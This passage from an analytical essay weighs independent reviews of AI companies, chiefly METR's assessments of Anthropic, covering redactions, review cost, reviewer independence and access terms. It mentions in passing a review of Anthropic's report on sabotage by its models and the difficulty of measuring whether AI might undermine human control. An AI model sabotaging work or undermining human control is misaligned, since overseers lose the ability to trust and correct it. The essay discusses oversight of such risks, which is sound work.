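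That disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had worded an estimate. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it would have left readers far more certain than the company was that the figure was below 2. A statement about a safeguard, such as "we delete recordings within 30 days", could hide a similar doubt.

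Private evidence has sometimes helped the company. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models and judged the redactions justified on balance. Companies that invite reviewers in probably expect to do fairly well, so these cases don't show what a review of a typical silent vendor would find.

A review could lower the meeting assistant's score below 50, which was the minimum only if the vendor's public statements were true. If the vendor had none of the four undocumented safeguards and didn't keep two of its five published promises, the score would be 30.

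### Cost

A thorough review takes far more work than reading a website. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, spent mostly on one question about one company. At the same rate, reviewing the 500 companies in Cybernews's ranking would take one person more than 260 years.

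METR (2026) based its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report partly on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. Smaller reviews can be worthwhile. An auditor could check the meeting assistant's deletion logs and staff permissions in much less time than METR's review took. The cost would be hard to justify for the copywriter alone, but the vendor could pay for one audit and show the report to every customer.

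If nobody will pay for a review, RockCyber's guide suggests that buyers interview the vendor's engineers and data managers themselves, record the remaining risk and who is responsible for it, and have the contract require new evidence whenever the vendor retrains its model. This is sensible for a hospital, but few small customers could get the interviews. The guide also calls a vendor with no evidence and an honest record of the risk safer than one with a thick binder and a six-month-old certificate. That goes too far, because recording a risk doesn't reduce it and old evidence is usually better than none.

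### Independence

A reviewer who depends on the company for access may hesitate to offend it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and too close to the industry, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

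The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and more courtesy on either side won't fix the problem. The criticism of its independence is harder to assess from the results. METR has published several findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and it took no payment for the autumn assessment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. But readers can't know what a reviewer less close to Anthropic would have concluded from the same files.

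Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and create a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. These rules would do more to limit conflicts of interest from money and careers than from friendships, which are hard to avoid in a small field.

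### Access, and what readers get to see

Reviewers can assess only what the company lets them see, and the terms of access have changed quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that, under newer terms, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

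Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give readers more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

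Cotra sees a broader danger in relying on such judgments, because no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and safety standards can't develop if the evidence stays private. Her objection is strong for questions like that one. It applies much less to a retention limit, because an auditor can check whether old files are gone, and two competent auditors should get the same answer.

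Reviewers can at least tell readers how much information is being withheld. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. An assessor who raises a vendor's score because of a private audit could attach a similar statement to each added point, along with the auditor's name, the date and the product tier the audit covered.
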